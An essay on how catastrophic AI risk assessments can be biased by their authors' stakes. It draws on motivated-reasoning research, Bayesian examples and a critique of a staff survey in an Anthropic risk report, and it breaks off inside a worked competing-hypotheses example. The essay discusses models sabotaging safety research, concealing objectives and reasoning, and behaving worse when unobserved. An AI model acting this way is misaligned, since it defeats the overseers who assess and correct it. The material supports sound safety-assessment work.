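# Designing AI risk assessments that resist their authors' prior commitments

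## Who writes AI risk assessments, and what they have at stake

A catastrophic AI risk assessment estimates how likely AI is to cause very large harm and gives the evidence for that estimate. AI companies write these assessments about their own products, and campaign groups, think tanks, forecasting researchers and panels of scientists write them too. Officials and investors use them to decide what to permit or fund. Most of these authors had a stake in the conclusion before they looked at the evidence, such as a job, a cause, a reputation or a published view. Such a stake is a prior commitment, and it may push an author towards finding either low or high risk. It does not make the finding wrong, but it leaves readers unsure how much of the finding came from the evidence.

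Other professions have the same problem and have developed procedures to counter it. Some intelligence analysts score each piece of evidence against every competing explanation. Some scientists write down which result would count against their hypothesis before they run an experiment. Organisations appoint a staff member to argue the other side, people who disagree run joint studies, and companies open their work to outside reviewers. AI developers and their critics have begun to borrow these procedures, with uneven results.

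### What an assessment contains

Safety engineers commonly describe a risk by what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply that scheme to AI and ask for two linked pieces of work. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They found that public estimates for AI mostly stop at measuring what a model can do. A high score on a virology test, for example, leaves open who would misuse the model, which safeguards they would meet and how much harm would follow. (All but one of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds AI risk models, so they have a stake in that recommendation too.)

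One example is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in February 2026. It covers four threats. One is sabotage, in which a model with wide access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic described what its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could do and how it behaved, including tests of whether it could hide its reasoning. It then described its safeguards, chiefly internal monitoring, security controls and audits that look for dangerous goals, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It rated the threat of novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

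Anthropic also gave two levels of risk for each threat. The first is the risk its own systems add to the danger from other developers, and the second is the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that reported only the first could call the risk small no matter how dangerous the industry as a whole had become.

Assessments usually end in a recommendation or a decision. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", reasoning that the work keeps the company in a position to do other beneficial things. This counts the author's own continued place among the leading developers as a benefit. That view may be sincere and correct, but it is the step in the document that a prior commitment could most easily influence.

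### What developers stand to gain and lose

A risk report is an AI developer's own published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic tried out the format in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that once a model passed a set level of capability, company policy at the time required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under a rule like that, a bad finding burdens the developer with extra safeguards or a later release.

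Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Staff share in this wealth. Early that year, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic acknowledged the tension between commercial success and safety in its prospectus for investors. The prospectus, as quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, admits that the company's success depends largely on building the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to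 develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

AI companies also have reasons to overstate risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' claim that Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor the leading firms. Anthropic had a further reason to include warnings in its prospectus, since omitting a risk from such a filing exposes a company to lawsuits, while overstating one seldom does. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

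Ten weeks before that filing became public, the same company had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) as low. The two statements are compatible because the rating covered models that existed in July 2026, while the prospectus also covered later ones. But an investor who read only the prospectus would get a very different impression of the company's opinion than an official who read only the risk report. Commercial interest did not stop the company from raising the rating, which had been "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

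### Campaigners, sceptics, forecasters and panels

Campaign groups and think tanks don't sell models, but they have other things at stake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, says in *The Problem* that its researchers currently believe the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Such an organisation has donors who share its view and staff who joined because of it, so researchers who came to think the danger was modest would risk their funding, friendships and standing. The AI Futures Project, a think tank, publishes detailed scenarios of how AI will develop, the latest of which, "AI 2040: Plan A", appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Publishing dates and mechanisms makes forecasters easier to hold to account, but it can also commit them to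 defending their predictions, even if they aren't campaigning for anything.

Sceptics also have a stake in their earlier positions. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered one round of warnings from Anthropic staff by calling their rhetoric "deranged" and arguing that the feared system amounts to an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries out the reply. His argument deserves an answer on its merits, but a writer who has used that word in public will find it hard to concede later that the warnings were partly right, much as MIRI would find it hard to withdraw its own.

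Money also connects the two camps. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer expects much of the staff's money to reach nonprofits aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and counts AI risk among its main concerns. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies already talking to potential donors. The pledge reduces the founders' personal gain from a higher share price, but they still have a motive to raise it because the causes they support would receive more. Some outside groups that assess AI risk may also come to depend on donors whose wealth comes from a company they assess.

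Forecasting studies put the same questions to many people and pool the answers. The participants often include subject experts and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. The organisers have less at stake in any particular number, but they choose the questions and the participants, and a participant who has already published an estimate has a reason to stand by it. Expert panels review the evidence for governments. The best-known of these reviews is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Panel members have their own published views and research programmes, and a panel that must agree on a single text has a reason to prefer wording that every member will sign.

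### One person on both sides

Readers can't sort every author into an industry camp that plays risk down or a worried camp that plays it up. Evan Hubinger, for example, fits neither. At Anthropic, he leads alignment science, the work of making models pursue the aims their makers intend, and he was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report. According to Bowman and colleagues, the reviewers accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though they raised doubts about some of the argument and evidence.

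In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed with him. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the same post he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", citing the company's latest risk report. He was worried about a later system that might emerge once AI began to improve itself.

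These judgments are compatible, since one concerns the models of 2026 and the other concerns models that nobody has built. Hubinger has competing interests, because he works for a company that makes its money selling models and leads a team whose work matters most if the danger is real. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took his post, which came weeks before the company sold its shares, for either a disastrous lapse in communications or deliberate fear marketing. If the same sentence can count as evidence of opposite motives, a reader learns very little about whether it is true by guessing at the motive.

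### Why mistakes are hard to catch

A weather forecaster who biases her forecasts finds out within days, but people who write AI risk assessments get almost no such correction. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check their estimates, and a safe decade is only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99. The ratio is 1.1, so a reader who began by trusting them equally should now favour the second by about 52 to 48. If both repeated their estimates every decade, it would take about 24 safe decades to favour the second by ten to one.

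Ratings in words are even harder to score, because no outcome would clearly prove "very low but not negligible" wrong. In the full text of the pilot, Anthropic (2025) explained that its authors did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. That explanation was candid, and a made-up figure would have been worse.

Much of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic removed passages from the pilot that might have helped people misuse its models or would have revealed commercial information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the redacted passages, and it again saw five that the public did not when it reviewed a later sabotage report (METR, 2026). Secrecy makes it hard to check alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. Coxon maintained that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private, which an outsider cannot check,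 and Axios' editors called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

The people best placed to fill these gaps are usually already committed. Most people who know an unreleased model well work at the company that built it, and those who spend years studying AI catastrophe tend to have thought it likely enough to justify the time. Excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the knowledge. Models may also become harder to assess. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

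### Five yardsticks for a method

Any procedure that promises better assessments needs a test of "better". Five are in use, and they measure different things.

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. About one in ten of the events that a forecaster rates at 10% should occur. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Both measures require known outcomes, and calibration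 requires many of them. Researchers therefore test methods on questions that can be checked, such as elections or events a few months away, and anyone who applies the results to AI catastrophe has to assume that the improvement carries over.

Logical coherence means that an author's probabilities obey the rules of probability. The chance of extinction by 2035 cannot exceed the chance of extinction by 2045. If a catastrophe requires three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then the probability of all three is 0.1, and an author who gives 0.3 has made a mistake. Readers can check this without waiting to see what happens. But another author who gives each step a probability of 0.1 gets 0.001 and is just as coherent.

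Agreement between opponents is the yardstick most easily misread, because people who began far apart can end up close together without their biases cancelling out. They may have split the difference. If one forecaster says 2%, another says 30% and they settle on 16%, whichever was nearer the truth has probably moved away from it. People can also agree because they have accepted the same arguments. Axios lists the physics laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25%. These figures are similar, but all three men have followed the same debate for years, and they were not estimating the same event. Hinton's figure is for human extinction, while Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly". Agreement is worth more when the parties had different evidence and reasons to resist each other, but even then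 they may have agreed on the wrong number.

The last criterion is whether a reader can check the reasoning. The reader should be able to follow it from evidence to conclusion, find the step the conclusion most depends on, and see what would have to change for the conclusion to fail. Passing this test doesn't make an argument correct, and a sound judgment may fail it because it rests on experience that its author cannot write down. But the test can find faults in an assessment even when no catastrophe has occurred to compare it with. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low", a criticism that holds whether or not the risk was in fact very low.

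## Motivated reasoning, and how it enters an assessment

A step in a risk assessment may lack support because the author made a mistake, or because the author wanted the conclusion it leads to and so checked the step less carefully. Psychologists call the second case motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or reports evidence. It is usually unconscious, so an honest author can do it.

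Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed psychological evidence that people who want to be accurate tend to reason in the ways they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer tend to reason in the ways most likely to produce it. They still have to build a justification that seems reasonable, which limits what they can believe. A homeowner who hopes her house is worth a million will struggle to believe it if the identical house next door has just sold for half that. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe against a comparable case, so people can make respectable cases for very different probabilities, and what they want to believe can easily influence which one they choose.

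### What people mistake for it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits a belief one already holds, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews many experiments in which people showed it with nothing at stake. In one task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and participants try to discover the rule by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and propose only triplets that fit their guess. If the rule is "any three numbers in increasing order", every answer they get is yes, and they never find out that they are wrong. An engineer who expects a model to be harmless may likewise run only the tests that a harmless model would pass, even if she has no financial stake in the result and would be grateful to learn of a danger.

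Deliberate spin is different because the author knows what the evidence shows and presents only part of it. Nickerson's example is the lawyer, whose job is to make a case for one side. He concedes that deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice, but the difference affects the remedy. The threat of a fine may deter a company from hiding a test result, but it will have little effect on a researcher who sincerely believes the result was a fluke.

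A field can also favor one conclusion even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 people look into AI risk honestly and 100 of them conclude that the danger is large. Half of those 100 take jobs studying it, as do 2% of the other 900. The field then has 68 members, and 50 of them (74%) think the danger is large, compared with 10% of everyone who looked into it. The same kind of selection happens at AI companies, since people who think a product may kill everyone are less likely to apply for a job building it. When a worried employee resigns, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even though none of them has changed their mind.

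An author may also have started from an unusual opinion and reasoned well from there. This case is the hardest to distinguish from motivated reasoning, and explaining why requires a little probability theory.

### How two honest people can disagree

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

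odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio is far from 1, and hardly bears on the claim when it is close to 1.

Suppose Ana and Ben are assessing the claim that a new model would disable its own monitoring if it got the chance. Ana's prior probability (her probability before seeing the evidence) is 1%, and Ben's is 30%. A test then finds behaviour that both agree is three times as likely if the claim is true. Ana's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. Ben's go from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. They saw the same evidence, agreed on its strength and made no error, yet the gap between them grew from 29 percentage points to 53. Ana would need five independent results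 of that strength, including this one, to think the claim more likely than not.

They may also disagree, just as honestly, about how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose the model passes a safety test. Ana thinks a safe model would pass 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30%, so for her a pass cuts the odds of danger to a third. Ben suspects that a capable and dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, so he puts both figures at 90%, and the pass doesn't change his odds. Neither can look up the right figure for a dangerous model, because nobody has a set of known dangerous models to run the test on. Wishful thinking can most easily influence likelihood ratios like these, since an author who chooses a convenient one isn't contradicting any known fact.

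Bayes' rule forbids treating both possible results of a test as evidence for the same conclusion. If a pass would lower someone's probability of danger, a failure must raise it, because the prior must equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is. A developer breaks this rule if it takes a pass as proof of safety but would have taken a failure as reassuring proof that its tests catch problems. So does a critic who finds misbehaviour alarming but would have found good behaviour equally alarming as a sign of concealment. A reader can detect this error only by knowing how the author would have interpreted the opposite result.

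Readers can therefore learn little from a conclusion alone about how its author reached it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how AI agents analyse data, illustrates this with two people who read the same reports of election irregularities. One updates a strong prior correctly, while the other looks for support for a favoured outcome. They may end with exactly the same view, so telling them apart requires observing how they reason.

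### What the experiments found

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They chose 48 undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against, and showed each of them two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it doesn't. The students read the result first, then a description of the method with criticisms of it, and gave ratings on scales from −8 to 8.

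In Guess and Coppock's (2020) account, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the study against it, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Supporters also reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points against it. When the students had read only the results, both camps reported moving towards whichever result they had just seen. They split after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave them something to object to. By then, supporters reported that even the study against deterrence had moved them 0.7 points towards the death penalty.

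Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people and got much the same ratings, but they disputed what the original study had shown. Every student in the 1979 study saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence on each side, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. They note that earlier replications which measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how far they had moved, found no polarisation. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that polarisation happens but is infrequent. The finding that people judge congenial studies more kindly has held up well, but the more famous claim that mixed evidence generally drives people further apart has not.

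Even when people judge agreeable findings more kindly, that doesn't prove a motive. An adult whose bathroom scale reads 20 kilograms rightly concludes that the scale is broken. Likewise, a student with good reasons to believe in deterrence can reasonably doubt a study that finds none. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise a general version of this objection to two standard designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods but vary whether the result suits the reader's politics. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly party. Both designs change other things that affect reasoning along with the motive, so the experimenter can't tell which of them caused the difference. The most obvious rival explanation is "plain old boring prior beliefs", according to the notes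 to a podcast with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe*.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, tested for motivated reasoning in a way that separates it from the effect of prior beliefs. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on topics such as crime and immigration. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be above or below the true answer. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, they had no reason to trust one message more than the other, whatever their prior beliefs. They nevertheless rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The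 effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and held up when Thaler repeated the experiment with new people a year later. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them.

That is good evidence that motive has an effect of its own, and that the effect was moderate in this setting. But the participants were members of the public answering quick questions online, whereas people who write risk assessments have training, colleagues and months to think.

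The most relevant evidence on professionals comes from an experiment by Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, described in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022). They gave dozens of research teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau analysed 1,253 statistical models from 71 of the teams, whose 158 members had said beforehand whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it strengthened support for social programmes, and teams against it tended to find the opposite. Five design choices, such as which countries to include and whether to count immigrants already present or new arrivals each year, accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Blind reviewers from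 the other teams rated the moderate teams' designs highest.

This would come close to demonstrating prior commitments at work in expert analysis, but the finding is in serious doubt. The raw averages barely differed (0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.019 for the nine anti-immigration teams), and the gap grew to 0.085 only after the original authors adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reported that the original authors' coding of those disciplines had in effect removed four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's wider check, in which 81 of 84 versions of the analysis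 showed no effect. The original authors replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the charge of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the critique requires them to change their conclusions.

The link to ideology is unproven. Neither side disputes that competent teams with the same data and question reached results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. That much freedom in the analysis would let a motive affect the result, whether or not one did here. The experiment also kept no record of which analyses the teams tried and dropped.

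### Five places where a wish can get in

An assessment starts with the choice of question, which can determine most of the answer. Suppose one author lists six things that must all go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, and gives each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then just under 5%. Another author lists six things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and also gives each 60%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 95%. Both authors gave moderate estimates for every item, and most of the difference between their results came from the form of the list.

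Motivated reasoning next affects the search for evidence. Nickerson's review describes people recalling reasons for the side they favour and few for the other, although they could produce opposing reasons when asked. A developer can collect months of uneventful use, and a campaigner can collect incidents. Both collections may be long and accurate but still be poor evidence, because a popular product will produce many uneventful days and many incidents whether or not it could cause a catastrophe.

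Next, the author decides which evidence to examine closely. Edwards (1996) takes up a suggestion by Lord and colleagues that people accept agreeable arguments at face value and scrutinise disagreeable ones. Software teams do the same when a safety test gives an alarming result and someone checks the code, finds a bug and runs it again, while a reassuring result goes into the report unchecked, along with any bugs. Even if every check is competent and honest, the remaining errors will mostly favour the author's existing view.

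An author can go wrong in deciding when to stop an analysis. Borjas and Breznau offer a fairly innocent explanation, which is that research takes time, so someone who finds an appealing result that makes a good story stops looking for alternatives. If each reasonable way of analysing the data has a 20% chance of giving the wanted result by luck, an author who tries up to five independent ways and stops at the first success will get that result 67% of the time.

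The last place motivated reasoning can enter an assessment is its wording, even when the analysis was sound. Suppose a model behaves well in all ten trials of a test. The assessment could say "We found no evidence of dangerous behaviour", or it could say that a model which misbehaves a quarter of the time would pass all ten trials about 6% of the time. Both statements are true, but an author who wants to reassure readers will naturally write the first, and one who wants to warn them will write the second.

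### How small biases add up

A slight bias at each of these places can produce a large error, because the effects multiply. Thaler describes motivated reasoning as an extra factor in Bayes' rule: people weigh the prior and the evidence correctly, then act as if they had received one more signal favouring what they want to believe. A factor of 1.3, for example, would turn an even chance into about 57%, a difference that few readers would question.

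Suppose an unbiased reading of the evidence gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the author makes five judgments that each inflate the odds by a factor of 1.3. The odds rise from 0.053 to 0.195, a probability of about 16%. If the author's bias runs the other way and each judgment divides the odds by 1.3, the probability falls to 1.4%.

| Judgments made | Each multiplies the odds by 1.3 | Each divides the odds by 1.3 |
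|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| One | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Two | 8.2% | 3.0% |
| Three | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Four | 13.1% | 1.8% |
| Five | 16.3% | 1.4% |

The two authors' estimates differ by a factor of nearly twelve, yet a reviewer who checked either assessment one judgment at a time might find nothing to object to. The estimates are so far apart because each author's errors all push in the same direction. If three of the five errors raised the odds and two lowered them, the result would be 6.4%, which is close to the correct figure.

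The factor of 1.3 is invented but not unreasonable. If the ratings in Thaler's experiment lay evenly on either side of 50%, his 9-point gap would mean a factor of about 1.2 in each direction, and five such biases would turn 5% into about 12%. The larger assumption is that the biases are separate and all push the same way. None of these experiments tested this by following one person through a whole assessment.

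### The survey of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains an unusually well-documented example of how an assessment can lean toward a conclusion. In it, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially AI research, because automating that might speed up AI progress dangerously. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The details come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

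The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could take over the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they had meant. It concluded that they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

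There is a good case for Anthropic's follow-up conversations. The threshold was complicated, people misread survey questions, and asking someone what they meant is better than guessing. Anthropic also publicly disclosed that five people had first answered differently. METR wrote that it had no reason to expect that the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. It still classed the follow-up as a minor issue, because staff may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey.

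Rechecking only one kind of answer biases the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 6 of 16 people hold the high-risk view, and each person has a 20% chance of ticking the wrong box. On average, 4.8 of the six tick the high-risk box, and so do two of the ten who hold the low-risk view, by accident. The first count is therefore 6.8, slightly too high. If the organisers then talk to everyone who gave a high-risk answer and find every mistake among them, the count falls to 4.8, because nobody talks to the 1.2 people who ticked the low-risk box by accident. Rechecking everybody would have given the correct count of six.

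The example also shows how far this flaw can explain Anthropic's final count of zero. If one member of staff had truly held the high-risk view, there would have been a 20% chance of missing that person. To miss six such people this way, all six would have had to tick the wrong box, which would happen about once in 16,000 surveys. So either most of the five really had misunderstood the question, or something in the conversations changed their answers, and the public record doesn't show which.

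One of the five never answered the question as Anthropic had defined it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

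The survey's answer options did more harm than the follow-up. If all 16 people had privately thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the published result would have been the same. Such a survey can't support a rating of "very low", even if everyone answers honestly. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. METR, which has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, also doubted that staff can judge such things well.

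The survey's framing leaned the same way. Staff were told at the start that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher company safety level, and the main question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The report also left out the word "modest" when it described the tool improvements, which made the staff seem to have ruled out more than they had. The question was about completely replacing a researcher, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction of the research, so even a firm "no" would have left part of the danger unexamined.

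METR called several of these flaws minor and agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from this model was very low. But the choice of answers, the one-sided follow-up, the framing and the summary all made the model look less capable, which is the pattern in the table above. This doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic engaged in motivated reasoning, because a hurried team that expected a low answer but had no stake in it could have written the same survey.

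### What an author's motive proves

An author's bias usually makes their conclusion weaker evidence, but people often argue that it makes the conclusion wrong. Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an impartial assessor writes "low risk" in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 10% of cases where it is high. A reader who started at 50% should be 90% confident that the risk is low after reading the report. Now suppose the assessor wants the risk to be low, and writes "low risk" in 98% of cases where it is low and 60% of cases where it is high. The same reader should then be only about 62% confident. The report is much less informative, but it is still weak evidence that the risk is low. If the assessor wrote "low risk" every time, the reader should stay at 50%. The report would be evidence of high risk only if the assessor wrote "low risk" more often when the risk was high than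 when it was low.

The same numbers show why people take notice when an author reports something unwelcome. The assessor who hopes for low risk writes "high risk" in 2% of low-risk cases and 40% of high-risk ones, a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 9 for the impartial assessor. Readers can make this adjustment only if they know which way the author leans, which is often unclear with AI companies because they have reasons to lean either way.

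If a critic can find a motive for every author, motives can't decide who is right, and anyone who dismisses a conclusion by pointing to a motive should expect the same treatment. The dispute over the immigration study went this way almost at once. Under *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, one reader joked that the paper by Borjas and Breznau was the one piece of evidence for ideological bias in the field. Another pointed out that it isn't clear which result a supporter of immigration should want, because some libertarians favour immigration in the hope that it will weaken support for welfare programmes.

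Some motives deserve more suspicion than others. An employee whose savings depend on a product's release has more at stake than an academic who once wrote a sceptical article. Control over the evidence also matters. A developer decides which tests to run on an unreleased model and which results to publish, so its motives can affect what evidence others see, while a campaigner's motives mostly affect their own reading of public evidence.

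A known motive is therefore a good reason to check an assessment, especially the evidence its author controlled and the judgments nobody else could repeat. METR's most useful objections to the staff survey came from this kind of checking. METR found that a missing answer had been counted as a no and that the lowest option on a scale covered everything up to 50%. Both would have been faults even if nobody who wrote the survey had owned shares.

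## Analysis of competing hypotheses and other intelligence techniques

METR found the faults in Anthropic's survey after the report had come out. Intelligence services try to prevent such faults with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures for forming a judgment. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst scores every item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Experiments have mostly failed to show that ACH stops people from favouring the answer they started with, which is what its inventor intended and why it looks well suited to AI risk assessment. One part of it is still worth keeping.

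### Why intelligence services adopted these techniques

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and inspectors found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. Some of the evidence had come from an informant code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked as a chemical engineer on Iraq's biological weapons. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that he had made these claims up.

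Official inquiries concluded that analysts had assumed Iraq was hiding weapons and had interpreted ambiguous evidence accordingly. Many people now cite their estimate of Iraq's weapons as an example of confirmation bias. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), who studied the problem at the research organisation MITRE, noted in a footnote to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that such anecdotal evidence "may itself be an instance of confirmation bias". Everyone who examined the estimate already knew it was wrong, and nobody had counted the correct estimates that analysts reached with the same habits.

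In 2004, Congress nevertheless required the agencies to use what it called alternative analysis. In 2007, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for written analysis. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The 2015 version also assigns probability ranges to terms. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and the lowest term, "almost no chance", means 1% to 5%. An AI company that followed this standard could not leave "very low" undefined, as Anthropic did. The scale would need finer steps at the bottom, though, because a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance call for very different decisions.

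Directive 203 doesn't require any particular technique, but ACH gives analysts a ready-made way to consider alternatives. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that a US government primer and a British defence handbook both teach it, and they find its popularity surprising given how few researchers had tested it. The primer also covers the key assumptions check, in which analysts list every assumption behind their conclusion, as well as devil's advocacy and competing teams, in which colleagues argue a rival case.

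### Heuer's eight steps, applied to an AI model

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as an eight-step procedure in a 1999 book. Suppose an AI company's safety team follows these steps to judge whether a new model is safe to release. The findings in this example are invented.

The team begins by listing every hypothesis it can think of, worded so that only one can be true. It settles on three:

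- **Aligned:** the model pursues the aims its developers intended.
- **Weak:** the model is misaligned but too weak to do serious harm.
- **Hiding:** the model is misaligned, could do serious harm, and is hiding it.

A full list would include a capable, misaligned model that made no effort to hide, but the team assumes it would have noticed one.

In the second step, the team lists its evidence, including anything it would expect to see but hasn't. The list has four items. The model has never succeeded at sabotage in hundreds of test trials. It skips required safety checks more often when told that nobody is recording its actions. Its written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like a test. The model also does well on long, difficult programming tasks.

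The third step is to put the hypotheses and evidence in a table, called a matrix, and mark whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Analysts can also mark an item as not applicable, or double the mark if the item is particularly strong.

| Evidence | Aligned | Weak | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful sabotage in tests | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Skips more checks when unrecorded | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
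| Remarks that tasks look like tests | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
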